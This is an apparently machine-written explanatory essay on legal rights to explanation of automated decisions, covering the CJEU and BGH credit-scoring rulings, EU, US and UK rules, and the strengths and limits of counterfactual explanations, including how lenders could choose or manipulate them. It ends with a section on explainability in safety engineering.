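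In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that a person may require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their personal data "by automated means" to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must use relevant information and be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". This passage is paragraph 66 of the judgment, reproduced in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

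The words "actually applied" and "specific result" largely settle the dispute of 2016 to 2018. The court described Article 15 as giving people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and what result it produced. It reached this conclusion partly by comparing the English text of the GDPR, which has "meaningful" information, with the French and Dutch texts, which use words for "useful". It also relied on the right's purpose, much as Selbst and Powles had, since people need to understand a decision to challenge it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that Article 22 doesn't spell out this right, but the court found in Article 15 most of what they said Article 22 lacked.

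According to the CJEU's press release on its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the test is whether the person can understand which of their data the controller used and how. This test is closer to causability than to explainability because it depends on the recipient as well as on what the system discloses. But the court does not require controllers to check that the person has understood.

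For the loan formula, the bank could meet the test in a few sentences. It could say that it took an income of 40 from a payslip and a debt of 5 from a credit agency, subtracted twice the debt from the income, and got 30, when approval needs 40. The court held that sending the person an algorithm is not enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. Presumably it meant complicated formulas, since the loan formula is also an algorithm and fits on one line. A bank that uses a neural network has a harder task, but complexity doesn't excuse the controller, so a bank that chooses a model it cannot explain takes a legal risk.

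In its judgment, the CJEU also suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far the result would have differed if their data had been different. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, although the court presents it as one possible way of being clear and doesn't make it compulsory. Whether such a statement would be enough by itself is a separate question.

### Trade secrets

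Dun & Bradstreet said little because its method was valuable and competitors could copy it. An Austrian statute supported the company by generally excluding the right of access when an answer would endanger a trade secret.

The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow a general exclusion like this. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

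Under this arrangement, a judge might examine the entire scoring model and the list of other customers, while CK receives only an account of how the model treated her. The authority or court can then check the controller's explanation against the model, which CK couldn't do alone. But this helps only if the authority or court has the expertise to do so, and CK would have to trust the result.

### Germany's highest civil court

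The CJEU left national judges the difficult question of when a lender can be said to "draw strongly" on a score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes German courts as divided on this two years after the 2023 judgment. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026), written in September, is harsher, arguing that most German civil courts had found new reasons to carry on as before and were failing to make EU law effective.

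On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the written judgments at length. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the stored data, the scores it had sent to companies during the previous year, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, recent credit applications and the length of the person's credit history. The letter also stated a "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The claimants wanted to know how the data, risk ratings and scores were related, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden had largely ruled in their favour.

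In all four of SCHUFA's appeals, the BGH set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. But the court's reasons include much that SCHUFA had opposed. If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It can't refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. This is a large change from 2014, when the same court let SCHUFA keep its weights secret under pre-GDPR law.

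The claimants' difficulty was the condition that a score must be decisive for a particular company's decision. The Dresden court must now examine separately whether each score meets it. The BGH also doubted that the base score is covered, presumably because no company uses it to decide anything, and it told the claimants to rewrite two requests that were too vague.

A customer who can't see a bank's files will struggle to prove that a score was decisive. Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that the BGH made this easier to prove by holding that courts should presume the score caused the refusal if SCHUFA sent it to a company that refused a contract shortly afterwards. Rijo reports that the BGH named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof.

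Suppose the bank requested a score on Monday and refused the applicant on Tuesday. Before October 2026, the applicant might have needed evidence of the bank's internal procedure. Now the timing supports a presumption that the score led to the refusal, and SCHUFA would have to give reasons to doubt it, for example that the bank refused because the applicant's payslip was forged.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the rest of the outcome. People who only want to know how SCHUFA rates them can't demand the weights until they have been refused a loan or a flat. Hubrig thinks this turns a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The criticism is reasonable for anyone about to apply for a mortgage, who would want to find a mistake beforehand. But the limit largely follows from the GDPR's wording, which ties the duty to decisions under Article 22.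 People can still ask for a copy of the data SCHUFA holds on them, which is often enough to find an error.

The judgments concern an old scoring model. SCHUFA has been introducing a new one since spring 2026, which, according to PwC Legal, is limited to 12 disclosed factors to meet the concerns of the CJEU and the German authorities. The BGH's interpretation of the GDPR will apply to the new model too.

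### New rights for people who apply for credit

German credit law has also changed. According to Hubrig, a new provision on scoring in the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. EU countries had to start applying the revised Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) on the same date. In April 2026, the German parliament's legal committee reported on the bill to implement the directive (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

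Article 18 of the directive covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review.

This duty is wider than the GDPR's because it applies even when automated processing is only part of the assessment, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the program's refusals. But it covers only consumer credit, whereas the GDPR's also covers decisions about, for instance, phone contracts and jobs.

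### An €825 million fine for automatic suspensions

Explanation duties also affect companies when no individual has asked for an explanation. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about it. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

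The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, and it concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 and Article 13, the duty to inform people when collecting their data. Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the fine, but the courts have not yet ruled.

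One fine covers both breaches, so its size can't show how much the missing information cost Uber. A better explanation wouldn't have been a complete defence, because a fully automated decision to close a driver's account is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, even if the driver knows exactly why it was made.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and Article 86 adds a right to explanation for some of them. The *deployer*, the party using the system, must provide the explanation when it bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine access to public benefits. Article 86 excludes one category on the list, systems for critical infrastructure such as electricity supply.

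A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose the bank's loan officer reads the score of 30, looks through the file and refuses the loan. If the officer gave the file serious thought, the decision may not be "solely" automated, so the duty to explain the logic under Article 15 of the GDPR may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would still apply, because the officer relied on the score. The bank would have to explain how the score affected the decision and what else mattered, such as a short employment history, but not necessarily how the system calculated the score. Article 86 therefore covers more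 decisions than Article 15 but may require less detail about the model.

The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An applicant whom a program refused without human involvement would therefore rely mainly on the GDPR, and a borrower may have the Consumer Credit Directive. The right should matter most in areas such as hiring and education, where people make the final decision with help from a system and no special rule on explanations exists.

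It is hard to say when the right in Article 86 begins. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections.

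On one reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because the legislature chose which provisions to delay and did not include it, and anyone can look up the list of systems in Annex III. On the other reading, the right has no effect yet, because Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems. Article 6, which is among the postponed provisions, makes a listed system high-risk and exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, so without it nobody can say which systems are exempt.

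The later date fits the structure of the Act better. Deployers often buy their systems and need information from the provider to explain decisions, and the provider's duty to supply that information, under Article 13, is also postponed. But the argument for August 2026 is reasonable, and until a court settles the question, a careful deployer would answer requests now. This adds little work for a bank, which needs much the same information for its duties under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

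### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed separate amendments to the GDPR. One would rewrite Article 22 to list the conditions under which controllers may make automated decisions, replacing the right not to be subject to them. The conditions would remain contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The amendment would add that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

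At present, a loan applicant can argue that the bank's automatic refusals aren't necessary, since loan officers managed without them for a long time. The amendment would remove that argument and make automated lending easier to justify. The proposal would keep the duty to give meaningful information about the logic, so protecting people would depend more on explanations and human review.

Another amendment would let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect applicants who ask for an explanation mainly to prepare a lawsuit, depending on how courts interpret "abuse".

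The Parliament and the Council have to approve the proposal before it can become law. The amendment that delayed parts of the AI Act was a separate measure and didn't change Article 22. The BGH applied the existing text in October 2026.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a statement of specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for one. The statement must give the *principal reasons* for the refusal, and it isn't enough to cite internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the European argument about what counts as "solely" automated doesn't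 arise.

The stated reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bank could send the refused applicant two phrases from the government's sample form, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". The applicant would learn which factors mattered but not how large the shortfall was.

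The commentary also suggests ways of choosing the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or it can compare the applicant with people who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons, as the loan formula shows. The refused applicant gets 40 points for income and −10 for debt.

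| Comparison group | Average income and debt | Applicant's shortfall on income | Applicant's shortfall on debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 and 4 | 50 − 40 = 10 points | −8 − (−10) = 2 points | Income |
| Applicants who just passed | 44 and 2 | 44 − 40 = 4 points | −4 − (−10) = 6 points | Debt |

The averages are invented, but the effect is general. A principal reason of this kind is a feature attribution, and, as with SHAP, it depends on what the applicant is compared with. A lender could lawfully use either method, so two lenders with the same formula and the same applicants could give different reasons.

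If the lender relied on a report or score from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to identify the agency and disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. An American applicant gets this list without asking, while a German applicant may have to ask SCHUFA and then argue about whether the score was decisive.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued two circulars about algorithms. In one, from May 2022, it stated that a lender can't excuse a vague or missing reason by saying that its model is too complex to understand. A footnote comes close to making faithfulness a legal requirement for post hoc explanations. Because these explanations only approximate the model, a lender that uses them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible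 for less interpretable models.

The second circular, from September 2023, warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on the sample form when the form doesn't list the true one. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The customer might need to know what kind of shop or purchase counted against them.

Circulars only interpret the law, and the bureau can withdraw them easily. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute, which only an Act of Congress can change, and from Regulation B, which only a formal rule change can rewrite. In 2026 a lender that sends inaccurate reasons therefore still breaks the law, whether a neural network or a loan officer made the decision.

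### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since moved in the direction that the European Commission now proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place. The strict conditions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. Under the safeguards, the controller must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if a clerk approves every refusal without reading it. The right of access still covers the logic of such decisions. UK courts are no longer bound by new CJEU judgments, but they may take the Dun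 & Bradstreet judgment into account. The Information Commission also has to write a statutory code, which should give controllers more detail.

### Legal duties and the explanations that match them

The table matches each duty to the types of explanation that come closest to it.

| Legal duty | Who owes it, and when | What they must explain | Closest types of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The controller, when it obtains the data | The logic of automated decisions and their likely consequences | System functionality |
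| GDPR, Article 15 | The controller, including a credit agency whose score is decisive, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Data and rationale for the specific decision, possibly with a counterfactual |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The controller, after an automated decision based on contract or consent | How to get human intervention and contest the decision | Responsibility |
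| GDPR, where the controller claims a trade secret | The controller, to the authority or court | The information it wants to withhold | Whatever is needed to check the explanation, up to the full model |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender, on request, if automated processing played a part | The credit assessment, and the logic and risks of the processing | Rationale and system functionality |
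| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a listed high-risk system, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Rationale for the whole decision, including the human part |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender, after refusing credit | The specific principal reasons | Attribution, as a short list without amounts |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The lender, after a refusal based on a credit report or score | The agency, the score and the key factors | Data and attribution |
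| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The controller, after a significant automated decision | Information about the decision and how to contest it | Rationale and responsibility |

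## Can a counterfactual explanation do what the law wants from it?

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations with the GDPR in mind. They considered what a person might want to do after being refused, and identified three aims for an explanation: to help the person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show what would bring a better result next time. They argue that counterfactuals serve all three aims, and that none of them requires an account of the model's internal logic.

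Wachter and colleagues' argument is strongest for models that nobody can easily describe. A modern neural network can have more than ten million adjustable numbers, while people can hold only about seven items in working memory. A law that made lenders explain such a network's logic to customers might therefore amount to a ban on using it. But a lender could run the network on altered inputs and send the customer one sentence about the result. The customer would need no mathematics to understand it, and competitors would learn very little from it. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect counterfactuals to "bridge the gap" between people who want reasons and companies that want to protect their methods. They would also like companies to go further than the GDPR requires and explain approvals as well as refusals, even when a human took part in the decision.

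The CJEU has given the idea limited support. In its 2025 judgment on the Austrian phone customer, the court treated a counterfactual statement as only one possible way to meet its test, which is whether people can understand which of their data the company used, and how. According to the court's press release, quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the explanation must also enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". Those are the first two aims, but counterfactuals are best at the third, advice about the future, which the court did not require.

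### One sentence from the bank

The bank subtracts twice an applicant's debt from their income and approves the loan if the result is 40 or above. Suppose it refuses an applicant who earns 40 and owes 5, and sends them only this sentence: "If your income had been 50, we would have approved the loan."

The sentence is useful advice as long as the bank doesn't change its model and the applicant's debt stays the same, but it is an incomplete explanation. The applicant learns that income mattered and how large the shortfall was, but not that the bank also considered debt. For that reason, the sentence would probably fail the CJEU's test on its own. The bank could add both recorded figures and the formula, but then the formula would provide most of the explanation.

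The sentence is least useful as grounds for a challenge. If the bank refused the loan only because a clerk typed a debt of 5 instead of 0, a sentence about income would not reveal the mistake. "If your debt had been 0, we would have approved the loan" would reveal it. But people can check their records this way only if the explanation happens to mention the wrong figure. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar error in a mortgage application and recommend the simpler step of showing people their records and asking whether they are correct.

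A counterfactual can be more helpful when the data are right but the model's general pattern doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model labels as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sensible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which assumption to dispute, but to use it he has to know how diet, iron, fatigue and his condition are connected.

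### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

An applicant whose data are correct may still object to the rule itself, for example because it counts debt double. A counterfactual can't address this objection, because it only describes what the same rule would do with different inputs. For the same reason, Huang and Grote separate recourse from *contestability*, which they define as giving people information they can use to demand that someone revoke a decision. A person who contests a decision thinks it may be wrong, which the company may prefer they don't find out, while a person who seeks recourse accepts the decision and tries to do better next time.

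In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) attacks technical explanations more broadly, arguing that they often create a "regulatory fiction" in which a company formally complies with a transparency duty but the customer gains nothing they can use. The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, which is the reasoning that supports it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and the steps that connect them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind the decision. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet a similar standard.

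A lender justifying the loan refusal might say that the applicant earns 40 and owes 5, that the law requires lenders to use relevant and accurate financial information, and that among past borrowers, owing a thousand more predicted as many missed payments as earning two thousand less. The applicant could dispute the figures, the statistics or their relevance. The counterfactual "If your income had been 50, we would have approved the loan" gives the applicant much less to dispute, because it can be true even if the lender's rule is unreasonable.

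Górski is right that the law's purpose requires reasons of this kind, but "regulatory fiction" describes a list of model weights better than it describes a counterfactual. In one of Górski's own examples, an applicant learns that the bank would have approved a younger person, and could use this to argue age discrimination. The law has also moved away from some of the narrow interpretations that Górski criticises. In 2023, for instance, an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights it applied across all cases, whereas the CJEU now requires a company to explain what it actually did with the person's data.

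A company can write a good justification for a decision it made on other grounds, as in the clerk's story about job changes. Counterfactuals can help catch this. If the bank claims that debt was decisive, someone can run the model with the debt set to 0 and see whether the decision changes. A sound explanation would therefore include the reasons for the rule and evidence that the model followed it.

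According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

### A mistake nearby

Some counterfactuals look like obvious evidence of a mistake. A model trained on German credit data refused a person who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved them for 1,382. It is hard to see why such a small difference should matter, or why asking for more money should help.

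Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) use this example in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* and then prove that such evidence can't show that the refusal was wrong. They call a decision wrong if it doesn't follow from the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts the bank considers and the level of risk it accepts.

Their proof assumes that two very similar applicants should get the same decision. If the model approves one and refuses the other, one of those decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. In a slightly adapted version of their example, a bank approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%.

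| Applicant | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who complains | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| A very similar person | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

The counterfactual is true, requires only a small change, and exposes a real error. But the person who complains has no claim to a loan, because the bank's mistake was to approve the other applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME's weights and Anchor's rules. In each case, a conflict between the explanation and a correct intuition shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. The intuition may also be wrong. For example, a lender can have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the adult can legally take on the debt.

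Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn a decision. The proof shows that a surprising counterfactual isn't enough to overturn a decision, but it could easily be enough to trigger a review. The German example would justify a close look at the model, which was very poor. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. Freiesleben and colleagues had let the model grow without limits and then picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, so the example shows only that such a case is possible.

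They also describe three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision:

- **Incorrect data.** The applicant proves that the true debt is 0, and the model approves the application once someone corrects the figure.
- **Overruling evidence.** The applicant provides a relevant fact that the model doesn't consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- **Predictive multiplicity.** Other models, built in the same way and just as accurate, disagree about the applicant.

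As an example of the last kind, suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 30 of them approve the applicant. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant, which is a strong argument for a human review. But this minimum is always the smaller of the two shares, so it can't exceed 50%. It can't show on its own that the refusal is more likely wrong than right, and Freiesleben and colleagues seem to go too far in treating it as grounds for reversal.

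### What a mention of race proves

Counterfactuals can provide better evidence when the complaint is about discrimination, because the applicant only has to show that the decision depended on something it shouldn't have, not that they would have repaid the loan. However, as Wachter and colleagues' law school experiment showed, a decision may still depend on a protected attribute such as race even when the counterfactual doesn't change it.

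Imagine a second bank that uses the same formula but deducts 10 points from members of an ethnic minority. A member of that minority who earns 50 and owes 5 scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, and the bank refuses the loan. Three explanations are equally true:

- "If you had not belonged to this minority, we would have approved the loan."
- "If your income had been 60, we would have approved the loan."
- "If your debt had been 0, we would have approved the loan."

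Each change raises the score to exactly 40. The explanation that mentions ethnicity proves that the decision depended on it, because nothing else changed. The other two come from the same discriminatory formula but don't reveal the discrimination, so an explanation that leaves out ethnicity can't show whether it affected the decision. An applicant who follows the advice about income would have to earn 10 more just to cancel out the penalty for belonging to the minority.

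The law could require the bank to test ethnicity directly for everyone it refuses, but a negative result would not rule out discrimination either. Suppose a bank deducts 5 points for belonging to the minority and 5 for being a woman. A minority woman with a score of 30 would score 35 if either characteristic were changed, and the bank would approve her only if both were. Huang and Grote note that the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Two yes-or-no characteristics have three combinations, and five have 31. Models can also discriminate through a *proxy*, such as a postcode in a segregated city. If the model has no input for ethnicity, the bank cannot change it in the test, although the postcode may have much the same effect.

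A positive result may not be enough to win a case. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that using a protected characteristic is sometimes lawful. In other cases the connection to discrimination needs separate proof. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. Employers that used personality tests rejected him, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview with a better test result, but not that his condition had lowered the result or was irrelevant to the job.

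These cases are a problem for the claim that counterfactuals serve all three aims. The same counterfactual can rarely both give useful advice and show discrimination, because useful advice concerns things people can change, such as income and debt, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as ethnicity, sex and age. If a bank limits its search to changes that applicants can make, as it should when giving advice, it will never produce evidence of that second kind.

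### The bank chooses which truth to send

Most refusals have many true counterfactual explanations, and the company chooses which one to give. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast this with cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for a bug, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. A bank has little reason to give a refused applicant the explanation most likely to support a complaint.

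They found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. The choice of model gives the company further freedom. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked on one type of model also worked on another. Even with the loan formula, the bank could suggest an income of 50, a debt of 0, or an income of 45 with a debt of 2.5. A bank that knew its debt records were unreliable could mention only income in every letter without writing anything false.

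Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's purposes when the two sides have opposing interests. Their experiments show how much freedom companies have to choose among explanations, but not how often companies abuse it. Abusing it would also carry some risk, because anyone who gained access to the model could look for the explanations the company had left out.

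A dishonest company could go further and design its model to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed how in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, by exploiting the local minima where a step-by-step search can get stuck. They trained models so that the search would find only difficult changes when it started from a real application, but much easier ones when it started from a slightly altered copy. In one example, the alteration was a half-year change in the applicant's age.

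A lender could secretly make this alteration for men and not for women. An auditor who ran the search on the real applications would find that men and women needed to make similar changes and conclude that the model was fair, but the advice men received would be much easier to follow. In tests on loan and crime data, the changes for the favoured group were up to 20 times smaller. The attack became less effective when the researchers started the search from random points, limited the search to fewer features or used simpler models. An auditor could use the first two defences only by controlling the search instead of accepting the lender's version.

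### Rules, audits and questions from the applicant

The simplest solution is a law that sets one distance measure and requires every lender to report the closest counterfactual, so that a bank can't choose a convenient one for each applicant. But the bank could still choose its model, and the closest counterfactual might leave out the wrong figure or the unlawful factor. A better rule might require one counterfactual for each important input and a separate test of each protected characteristic. This would be easy to follow for a formula with two inputs, but a letter about a model with 20 inputs would be long, and for some inputs, no change to that input alone would reverse the decision.

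Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, suggest a standard that such rules could use. They think a legal explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases had different outcomes. A counterfactual directly answers the second question. They also propose that regulators treat the explanation system separately from the AI system that makes decisions. The bank could then keep a complicated model, while a regulator checked that the explanations were true and set the rules for choosing them. This would make Slack and colleagues' attack harder, because the regulator could control how the search starts.

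Bordt and colleagues raise a strong objection to relying on such checks. To verify an explanation, an examiner has to be able to run the model on chosen inputs. But an examiner who can do that would learn more by ignoring the company's explanations and testing the decisions directly, for example by submitting thousands of applications and comparing the results for men and women. This is a better way to look for discrimination, but it doesn't replace explanations for individuals, because an audit of the whole model won't tell one applicant that a clerk typed 5 instead of 0.

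Several recent proposals would let applicants test the model themselves. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) calls for "counterfactual interrogation rights", under which people could change the inputs, see whether the decision changes and use the results in an appeal. Huang and Grote recommend similar access, as do Freiesleben and colleagues. An applicant wrongly recorded as having a debt could enter 0, see that the model approves the loan, and send the bank proof of the correct figure. An applicant who suspected discrimination could change only the ethnicity entered.

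Results like these would fit the way many legal disputes already work. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring a civil case in the United States generally must offer some evidence of a mistake or wrongdoing before the other side has to explain itself. A counterfactual the applicant chose could provide that evidence, even if it didn't prove the whole case.

Companies would again risk revealing their models. If the bank returned exact scores, a person who knew that it used a weighted sum of income and debt could work out the formula from three well-chosen applications. Yes-or-no answers would reveal less, and the bank could also limit the number of questions. Huang and Grote accept that some limit is necessary, partly because repeated questions can expose other people's personal data.

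Applicants allowed only a few questions would need to choose them well, and many wouldn't know what to ask. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but he might not have suspected that it could affect a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people case workers who understand the law, the statistics and previous complaints. This would make counterfactuals much more useful for challenging decisions, but also much more expensive than the single-sentence explanations that first made them attractive. They leave open how much of that cost society should accept.

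## What can explanations contribute to safety?

Unlike a refused loan applicant, who wants to understand one decision, a safety engineer has to show that a system will behave acceptably in cases nobody has seen yet. Engineers usually do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a broad claim, such as "this car can drive itself safely on this route in dry weather", and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. For example, test drives might support the smaller claim that the car detects pedestrians at night.

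*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes why machine learning makes such arguments harder to build. Developers of ordinary safety-critical software write down what it must do, refine those requirements at each stage and check the code against them. With machine learning, they instead train a model, measure its performance and adjust it repeatedly, so a reviewer can't trace a requirement to a particular part of the model. McDermid and colleagues think explanations can provide some of the missing confidence. They distinguish explanations given before, during and after a prediction, which roughly correspond to testing a system before release, supervising it in use and investigating it after harm.

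### Finding shortcuts before release

A model has learned a *shortcut* if it gets the right answers in its training data for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. In 2018, Zech and colleagues showed that it relied on features specific to each hospital instead of signs of disease. These included the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left and right. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so a network that recognised the hospital could do well without using any information about the lungs.

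The researchers also tested the network on X-rays from a hospital it had not trained on, and it performed worse. This showed that something was wrong, and the heat maps suggested that the network was relying on the tokens. An engineer could check this by covering the token in an image and running the network again to see whether the output changes.

Other shortcuts leave no visible mark. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) mentions a visible shortcut, surgeons' ink marks on skin, which influenced a network for recognising melanoma. It also warns about hidden variables such as the patient's age, the date when a laboratory prepared a slide, and the scanner that photographed it. A scanner can slightly alter the colour of every pixel, which leaves no particular region for a heat map to highlight. Different heat-map techniques also often disagree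 about the same image. Explanations can therefore support the claim that a particular shortcut has been found and removed, but not that there are no shortcuts.

Some patterns are dangerous to act on even though they accurately describe the data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* also describes work by Caruana and colleagues on predicting which pneumonia patients were at risk of complications. In their data, patients with asthma had a lower risk, but only because hospitals gave them more aggressive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that was protecting these patients. The researchers noticed the problem because one system trained on the data produced readable rules, including one that linked asthma to lower risk.

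In terms of Pearl's levels, the model had learned a correct association but would have been wrong about the effect of an intervention. Testing the model at a second hospital would not have revealed the danger if that hospital also treated asthma patients aggressively, but a doctor who read the rule could see the danger immediately.

### Why a safe margin needs a proof

Engineers also need to know how far an input can change before the decision changes. In *Information fusion as an integrative cross-cutting enabler*, Holzinger, Dehmer and colleagues (2022) note that even the best machine-learning models are sensitive to small perturbations. They treat verification and explainability as a single area of research for medical AI.

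A counterfactual explanation can correctly identify a change that would alter a decision without identifying the smallest such change. That may be enough for a loan applicant, but an engineer checking whether a small change in a sensor reading could stop a car from braking needs to know that no smaller change than the one given would do so.

Suppose a car combines the readings a and b from two sensors like this, and brakes if the score is at least 4:

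score = max(0, a + b − 10) + max(0, a − b)

The expression "max(0, …)" replaces negative numbers with 0, as many neural networks do. The readings are a = 10 and b = 6, so the score is 6 + 4 = 10 and the car brakes. We define the distance to another pair of readings as the larger of the changes in a and b.

A search like the one for counterfactual explanations might find a = 6 and b = 6. The score is then 2 + 0 = 2, and the car doesn't brake. This failure is 4 away, so 4 is an *upper* bound on the distance to the nearest failure. The search may have missed a closer one.

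*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove something about every input in a range, instead of testing examples. A simple method finds the lowest value that each part of the formula could take. If both readings can change by up to 1.5, a + b − 10 can't fall below 6 − 3 = 3, and a − b can't fall below 4 − 3 = 1. The score is therefore at least 4, so the car always brakes. This makes 1.5 a *lower* bound on the change needed to cause a failure.

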